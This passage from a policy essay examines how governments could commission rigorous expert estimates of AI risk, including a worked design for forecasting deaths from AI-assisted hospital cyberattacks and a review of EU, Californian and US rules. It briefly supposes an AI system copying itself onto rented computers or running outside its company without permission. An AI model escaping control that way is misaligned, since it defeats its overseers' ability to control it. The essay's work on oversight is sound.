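It's also hard to say what p₀ refers to. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a deadly impact if nobody intervenes. If they also counted our chance of deflecting the asteroid, the risk would look smaller, and someone might wrongly conclude that we don't need to prepare to deflect it. Climate scientists can likewise describe a world in which nobody has an incentive to cut emissions.

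The same reader saw no such starting point for AI. There is no risk unless people build AI, and if they build it, they will also try to make it controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that a world with advanced AI and no mitigation is unrealistic, and that probabilities are useless for this subject.

Circular A-4 tells an agency to compare a rule with the world as it would look without that rule, including whatever companies would do anyway, so the agency doesn't have to imagine a world with no mitigation at all. The organisers of an elicitation could ask experts for the probability of a defined catastrophe by 2035 if outside testing stays voluntary, and again if the law requires it. The same experts need to answer both questions, because if sceptics answered one and worriers the other, the gap between the groups would swamp any effect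 of the rule.

Only one of the two worlds, with the rule or without it, will ever exist, so nobody can score both estimates. The world without the rule also keeps changing. Once companies have promised to hire outside auditors, a law requiring auditors adds less, unless the companies break their promise. The two scenarios that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel are the closest anyone has come to such a pair of estimates, but the one with mitigations was too vague for an official to estimate its cost.

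### Who has to justify a guess?

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Because advocates were using high estimates to argue for limits on AI, the essay examines why estimates might be too high and sets aside reasons they might be too low. They say low estimates would need the same scrutiny if people ever used them to argue for restrictions.

This rule is sensible because, if an unsupported number were enough, anyone could obtain a restriction by naming a large enough disaster, and a government that had accepted one such number would struggle to refuse the next. A restriction also causes certain and immediate losses, such as a start-up losing its product, whether or not the forecast was right.

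Critics answer that uncertainty cuts both ways. Another commenter accepted that the forecasts are unreliable, then asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know which policies raise it. (They promised to argue the point in a later essay.)

Grace points out that declining to act also rests on a guess. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she adds that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. Publishing a guess also lets other people challenge it, which they can't do when a minister privately thinks the danger is science fiction and so never introduces a bill.

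The argument from freedom applies to the public as well as to developers, because the public never shared the start-up's hunch that its product is safe, just as the start-up never shared the forecaster's hunch that AI is dangerous. Anyone killed by the product would lose more than a start-up forced to close.

Better forecasts wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is partly about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. Legislators have answered that question differently for different products, and they would have to answer it for AI too. In the United States, a company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but it can usually sell a new kitchen gadget without such proof.

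The evidence a regulator needs can also depend on how restrictive the rule is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts need less justification when they support lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption. By the same reasoning, a duty to report accidents should need much weaker evidence than a ban on open models. Their objection is therefore convincing against the ban but much weaker against the reporting duty.

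### If an agency rejected every number

An agency that accepted the whole critique and rejected every probability of AI catastrophe still wouldn't know that the risk is small. It would need a further premise to decide what to do. For example, it could justify doing nothing by assuming that governments should ignore dangers they can't measure, or justify stopping development by assuming that nobody may build what they can't prove safe, but rejecting the probabilities supports neither assumption.

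Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Better computer security at AI companies would probably meet that standard, because it also protects ordinary trade secrets from theft.

But the second half of that test could rule out sensible precautions. A smoke alarm is a waste of money in a house that can't burn, but people who don't know whether their house can burn would be right to buy one. Similarly, a cheap emergency plan for shutting down a runaway AI system does little good if the risk is negligible, so it could fail the test, even though most people who put the risk at 0.1% would want the plan as much as those who put it at 20%.

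The commenter who said that uncertainty cuts both ways proposed a matching test, that policies should also help on balance if the risk is high. This would exclude rules that make a bad situation worse. But a policy could pass both tests and still be far too weak if the pessimists are right, so an official who relied only on such policies would be betting that they are wrong.

### What current AI rules ask for

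Governments have already written rules for advanced AI, and companies can follow most of them without stating a numerical probability of catastrophe.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a probability estimate. Companies that sign the part covering the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

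The next paragraph of the code lets companies give their estimates in words. Estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one example is a table entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". EPA's science advisers disagreed widely about what "likely" meant, so two companies could both write "unlikely" and mean very different things. The code also requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimating risk, so if numerical methods improve, a company may find it harder to defend still writing "unlikely".

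Under the code, a company decides whether to release a model mainly by using tiers that must be "defined in terms of model capabilities". Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. Companies must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible errors and the past accuracy of similar assessments, and they must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict the developer. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data.

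The code requires companies to estimate when they expect to have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of their existing models, and for this question it does allow "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates." These are forecasts of AI milestones, the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor support, and they can later be checked against what happened.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to one of several kinds of incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". The largest developers must publish how they set thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and what they do when a model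 reaches one. Most p(doom) estimates are about disasters far larger than an incident that kills 60 people, so a regulator enforcing this law would learn little from them.

The White House commitments of September 2026, signed by President Trump and the leaders of six companies, call for even less estimation. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes their text. Companies are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor assesses whether they "are operating as intended", and a committee of the board oversees the work. The quoted text doesn't mention probabilities. An auditor could truthfully report that every control works as designed even if the company's system is too dangerous to release, because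 the controls might be the wrong ones.

The commitments are also voluntary. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the commitments create no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

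A separate federal framework for reviewing advanced AI systems might call for more. The framework supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, but the government had not published it by 9 September. That day, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to release it. Outsiders could not then check whether the framework called for risk estimates or what standard any estimates had to meet.

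### Preparing without a forecast

Governments can also prepare for a disaster without estimating its probability. From 2008 to 2020, pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues take this as a warning against preparing for one predicted event. They propose capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners already use. These planners start by asking what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises.

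Suppose an unreleased AI system copies itself onto rented computers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally shut the computers down. They can answer these questions without knowing whether the event has a 10% or a 0.01% chance.

In the first of the method's three steps, the team has planners collect scenarios in four classes: AI-enabled biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. Within each class, planners look for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm is intended. This should prevent the kind of imbalance found in an older set of 15 US planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

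For each scenario, planners then ask whether each government capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Finally, they choose a decision rule. Under a "no-regret" rule, for instance, they favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm, while under an insurance rule they consider only the worst cases.

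In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule used to rank them. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start on those two before its experts agreed about the risk. But the team did the ratings itself, with at most two per capability, and says it doesn't hold the results strongly.

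The method still involves some judgments about likelihood. Counting every scenario equally gives a far-fetched one as much influence as a plausible one, and when several scenarios fit the same combination, the team picks the more severe. The ratings are also expert judgments, so officials who relied on them would have to ask who the raters were, what evidence they saw and who reviewed their work. The plan covers only what a government does once a crisis has begun, so it can't help an official decide whether to let a company release the system that might cause one.

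## What would an AI risk assessment able to meet the standards require?

A regulator could commission a new estimate, designed from the start to meet the four conditions, instead of choosing among those already published. Suppose a government is deciding whether to make AI companies let outside testers check a new model's hacking skills before releasing it. One fear behind the proposal is that criminals will use AI to shut down hospitals, so the health ministry wants to know how many people such attacks might kill within three years.

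### Naming the decision and defining the harm

The ministry starts by stating publicly which decision the estimate will inform. EPA's task force puts this step first because the purpose affects which experts to choose, what they read and what kind of answer they give. Here, the experts need to estimate the risk once with the testing law and once without it.

The question "How many people will AI-assisted attacks on hospitals kill?" would fail the clairvoyance test. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether to count a patient who died because the ambulance drove to another hospital 40 minutes away, and whether a gang that hits 30 hospitals in one night has carried out one attack or 30.

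The term "AI-assisted" causes the most trouble. Jackson and colleagues report that public trackers in cybersecurity typically don't record what AI contributed, and that it is hard to say how much of an incident was due to the AI rather than the people using it. The ministry could count an attack as AI-assisted if investigators find that the criminals used an AI model to get into the network, write the malicious software or spread from one machine to the next. It should also ask for forecasts of all attacks on hospitals, which somebody can still check if investigators can't tell whether AI was used.

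The question then becomes how many people the deadliest AI-assisted cyberattack on the country's hospitals will kill, counting only attacks that begin between 1 January 2029 and 31 December 2031. Everything one group does in a single campaign counts as one attack. A death counts if independent doctors find that the patient would probably have lived at least 30 days longer had the computers worked. The period starts in 2029 because the study could take until the end of 2028.

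The policy scenarios need the same care. In the first, testing stays voluntary. In the second, from the start of 2029, no company may offer a new model in the country until an approved tester has reported on it, and the company must stop the model from giving any help that would let a novice disable a hospital's network. This second scenario is detailed enough for an official to work out its cost, unlike the one sentence about "pragmatic" efforts that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel.

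### Dividing the question among specialists

A network specialist can judge how likely criminals are to disable twenty hospitals for a week, but probably can't say how many patients would die. An emergency doctor can estimate the deaths, but probably not the likelihood of the attack. EPA's task force suggests splitting a question that spans fields so that each specialist answers the part they know. In its example, one group estimates how much of a chemical gets into the body, and health scientists estimate the effect of that dose on deaths.

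For the hospitals, assume that only a long outage could kill more than 50 people. Then

P(over 50 deaths) = P(long outage) × P(over 50 deaths | long outage)

With some invented answers, the result might be

testing voluntary: 8% × 25% = 2%

testing required: 6% × 25% = 1.5%

The network specialists might expect only this small improvement because criminals could download a model from abroad.

If an attack above the threshold would kill 200 people on average, lowering its probability by half a percentage point prevents one expected death. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth $10 million over three years, quite possibly less than the testing would cost. The ministry shouldn't reject the law on that basis, because the same tests might also prevent attacks on power stations or thefts from banks. Each of those harms needs its own question. Narrow questions are easier to answer well, but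 each covers only a small part of what a rule might achieve.

### Choosing the panel

To meet the representativeness condition, the ministry invites nominations from the public and publishes its selection criteria. It needs experts on hospital computers, emergency medicine, criminal gangs and AI model testing. It also needs some people who think AI has made a big difference to hacking and some who think it has made hardly any.

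The panel doesn't have to be large, but its members should have learned what they know in different places. EPA's task force cites research showing that extra experts add little when their judgments are closely related. If we average estimates that are equally reliable, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twelve experts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 5.7 independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.8, and a hundred of them would be worth only 2. The ministry would therefore learn more from one criminologist who has never met the others than from dozens of extra people who read the same AI forums.

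Practitioners haven't settled who should pick the experts. If the ministry picks them, critics can accuse it of choosing people who will give the answer it wants, but it has less control over quality if a contractor does. In the United States, an agency that lets a contractor run the whole process avoids the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings. This saves time but makes the process less open, so the agency should still publish the nominations and the reasons for each choice.

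Conflicts of interest are harder to handle. US rules distinguish a conflict of interest, which is financial, from an "appearance of a lack of impartiality", which need not be. An engineer with $2 million in AI company shares has a conflict of interest. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI, or mocking the warnings, might appear partial without owning any shares. If the ministry excluded all of these people, it would lose much of the available knowledge.

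One compromise is to treat company staff as witnesses. They could add documents to the evidence file, explain their tests and answer the panel's questions, but their probabilities wouldn't count towards the result. The ministry could accept people with strong opinions but no financial stake, if it includes both sides and publishes their interests.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar rule: outsiders who assess the company's models shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult in practice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators from METR use equipment and office space that Anthropic supplies.

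The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe added that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it has sold services to. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

### The evidence file and the companies' secrets

Every panel member should read the same file before giving any numbers. For the hospital question, the file would contain records of past attacks, studies of how patients fared during outages, and tests of what AI models can do on realistic networks. It should also include the best papers arguing that the danger is exaggerated.

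AI companies hold some of the most useful evidence and don't publish it, but outside evaluators have begun to see it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

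A later study was less open. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data so it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have read it differently, but outsiders can't check this without seeing what was redacted.

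Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to EconoTimes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers that material was redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it.

OpenAI's terms were stricter in June 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account.

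Even a parliamentary committee can be refused the full evidence. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

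A ministry with access to such evidence could reduce the problem by asking for two sets of estimates and publishing both. The experts would first answer from the public file, then read the companies' confidential evidence under a secrecy agreement and answer again. If their median estimate of the chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people rose from 2% to 6%, readers would learn that the confidential evidence was alarming without learning what it was. If the median stayed at 2%, readers would have less reason to worry about the redactions. In either case, they would still have to trust that the companies had handed over everything relevant.

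### Testing and interviewing the experts

Before the main interviews, the experts answer seed questions. They could give ranges for how many of the country's hospitals will report an outage of more than 24 hours in the next three months, how long the typical hospital will take to recover, or how far the next major AI model will get into a simulated hospital network. The true answers will be known while the study is still running, so the organisers can check whose ranges were too narrow.

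Two interviewers then meet each expert alone. One way to ask for the probabilities is to fix the probability and ask for the matching number, as Cooke's method does with its 5%, 50% and 95% points. This works badly for rare disasters. A doctor who thinks there is a 97% chance that no attack will kill anyone would answer zero at all three points, and the ministry would learn nothing about the worst cases.

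The other way is to fix the number of deaths and ask for the probability. The interviewers would ask for the chance that the deadliest attack kills at least one person, more than 10, more than 50 and more than 500. They should then restate each answer as "1 in X" and ask the expert whether it still seems right, because the 2022 tournament's organisers got very different answers from the public in different formats.

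If one expert asks what a term means, every expert should receive the reply. Otherwise the experts in the first and fifth interviews may answer different questions.

After the interviews, the experts meet to compare their answers and reasons. EPA's task force treats this meeting as optional, but it seems worthwhile here because the experts know such different things. A hospital engineer might point out that most wards can run on paper for three days, which the network specialists hadn't known. The experts then revise their answers in private, without having to agree with the group. The organisers record both rounds of answers, along with the reasons for each answer and for any change.

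### Review, publication and revision

Independent reviewers read the plan before the first interview and the full study after the last one. At least one reviewer should be a specialist in elicitation. Hospitals, AI companies and patients' groups can also comment on the plan, but they don't decide its contents. The ministry publishes the reviewers' reports with a written reply to each point.

Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports show that such exchanges are possible. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists, among its evidence, responses to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report.

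The reviewers don't always agree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. This scrutiny of the company's conclusions is useful, but the ministry's reviewers would judge only the method.

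Publishing the full hospital study would help criminals, since it might reveal which supplier's software most hospitals can't run without. Participants in the workshop on risk models thought the structure of a model is often more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, which tend to be more sensitive. The ministry could therefore publish the steps, the anonymous final estimates and most of the reasons, but withhold details of particular weaknesses. Reviewers with security clearance would rerun the calculation on the full data and report publicly whether they got the same result. This would only partly meet the transparency condition, but it is better than asking the public to trust the ministry alone.

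Hospitals and companies may also hide weaknesses because they fear lawsuits. The workshop's participants suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for sharing information. It was created because companies were reluctant to give data directly to their regulators.

Finally, the ministry sets a date for revising the estimate. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants also wanted updates after important events, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new type of attack. The organisers could keep a list of the assumptions behind each number so that they know which estimates to reopen. If the network specialists assumed that no public model can take over a hospital network unaided, and a test shows that one can, the organisers would reopen the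 estimates that rely on that assumption, but they wouldn't need to ask the doctors again how many patients die in a week without computers.

### How long it takes and what it costs

The slowest part is often the preparation. EPA's task force gives these times:

| Task | Months |
|---|---|
| Define the problem | 2 |
| Divide it into parts | 2–6 |
| Work out what expertise the panel needs | 2 |
| Plan the contract and hire a contractor | 3–5 |
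| Set criteria and recruit experts | 1–3 |
| Vet the nominees and choose the panel | 1–2 |

These tasks take 11 to 20 months if done one after another, though some can overlap. All of them come before any expert gives a number.

AI may change a great deal during an 18-month study. According to White's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. If that pace continued, the study would span as much progress as three years at the earlier rate. By the time the panel finished, the models described in its initial file would be obsolete.

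Organisers can reduce the problem in two ways. First, they can ask about levels of model ability instead of dates, as Murray and colleagues do. An estimate of what a gang could do with a model that passes a certain test is still useful if such a model arrives a year early. Second, they can keep the panel, the interviewers and the contracts in place between studies. They could then skip most of the tasks in the table for the second question, and an update might take weeks.

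EPA has paid $200,000 to $2 million for each elicitation, so ten separate studies of narrow questions would cost $2 million to $20 million. The task force cites outside estimates half as high, at $100,000 to $1 million for a study with face-to-face interviews. A standing panel should cost less per question because recruitment and training are paid for only once.

Questionnaires would also save money, but the task force warns against cutting the parts of the process that control bias. If a ministry dropped the interviews, the training and the shared file, it would be left with something close to an ordinary survey.

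The shortage of people who understand both AI and cybercrime may be a bigger limit than money. Splitting the hospital question helps a little, because the doctors then don't need to know anything about AI.

### Why extinction by 2100 would pass fewer tests

The ministry could use the same process for the question of human extinction. The result would be better than most published estimates, but it would still fail several tests that the hospital question passes.

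| Test | Deaths from a hospital attack, 2029–2031 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear outcome | Yes, with rules for counting deaths | Mostly, if it means a population below 5,000 |
| Stated policies | Two written scenarios | Nobody can specify seven decades of policy |
| Relevant experts | Doctors, engineers, security specialists | Disputed |
| Shared evidence | Past attacks, outages, tests of AI models | Tests of AI models, but otherwise mostly arguments |
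| Seed questions | Close to the real one | Remote from the real one |
| Published answers and reasons | Yes, with some details held back | Yes |
| Independent review of the method | Yes | Yes |
| Check against what happened | In 2032 | Too late to be useful |

An expert assessment of extinction risk does as well as one about hospitals on publishing the answers and having the work reviewed, because the organisers control both. It does worse where the process needs evidence such as past cases or a result within a few years, which more interviews and a bigger budget wouldn't supply.

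The people most worried about AI are mainly worried about harms far larger than a hospital attack. A government that considered only questions that pass every test would study the smaller dangers carefully and ignore the largest one, but it would mislead the public if it treated the extinction estimate as equally sound.

A reasonable compromise is to ask the panel both kinds of question and publish the results separately, with the failed tests listed next to the extinction figure. The panel could also answer questions about events that might come before a loss of control, such as whether any AI company will report by the end of 2030 that one of its systems ran on outside computers for more than a day without permission. The answer will be known within a few years, and both sceptics and people who are worried can say beforehand how it would change their minds.

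### Who could run it

The most obvious candidates are the national AI security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests AI systems' hacking skills on simulated networks, so it could supply part of the evidence file. But White says it also works with Anthropic on the safety and security of the company's models. The institute would therefore be a poor choice to run the panel under the rule that nobody should both help a developer and audit it. If its access to the models depends on the companies' goodwill, it also has a reason not to upset them.

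The International AI Safety Report has broader support. Experts from many countries, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, write it for governments. It reviews existing research and would be a good starting point for an evidence file, but it doesn't include elicitations or inspections of companies' confidential evidence. Some sceptics would also object to Bengio as chair because he has often warned about the dangers of AI.

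A large international body also faces political pressure. Workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines many independent models into one assessment. However, Jackson and colleagues note that its need for consensus has left it open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate was changing. An AI version would face similar pressure from companies and the countries that host them. The host of an elicitation can at least publish disagreement instead of negotiating a consensus.

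The third option is a standing panel with its own small staff of interviewers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows that hundreds of experts will answer questions about AI repeatedly, but its members fill in surveys, and no government has to respond to the results. An official version could take public nominations, as EPA's Science Advisory Board does, and draw a different group of eight to twelve people for each question. It should replace some members every year, because experts who spend years discussing the same subject together will probably start to think alike. Under the formula for related experts, twelve people who think alike provide about as much information as two independent experts.

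The standing panel seems the best choice, provided it belongs to a public body that neither promotes AI nor helps companies build it. The security institutes could supply test results, and the International AI Safety Report team could check whether the evidence file leaves out important research. Keeping these jobs apart would cost more than giving them all to one institute, but no organisation would have to review its own work.

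### What exists and what is missing

| Part | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written guidance on elicitation | Exists, from EPA and EFSA |
| A method for splitting attacks into steps | Exists, tested in depth only for cybercrime |
| Experts willing to answer repeatedly | Exist, but answer surveys rather than interviews |
| Evaluators with access inside AI companies | Exist, but the companies can redact what they publish |
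| Public reviews with replies | Exist for some companies' risk reports |
| Reliable records of AI's part in attacks | Mostly missing |
| Legal protection for people who disclose risks | Still a proposal among risk modellers |
| Full access to company evidence for an official panel | Missing, as far as we know |
| An official body with the job of running the panel | Missing, as far as we know |

Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence. Governments should read that proposal with some care, because Anthropic is one of the companies the evaluators would assess.

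Access to the evidence is probably the hardest missing part to secure by voluntary agreement. Anthropic says it made the redactions because rivals could use the information, and any company competing with others has the same reason. A law could instead let a few panel members and reviewers read the evidence in a secure room, with criminal penalties for leaking it. Tax inspectors already see companies' private accounts on similar terms. The companies would keep their secrets from one another, and the panel could publish its estimates without asking their permission.
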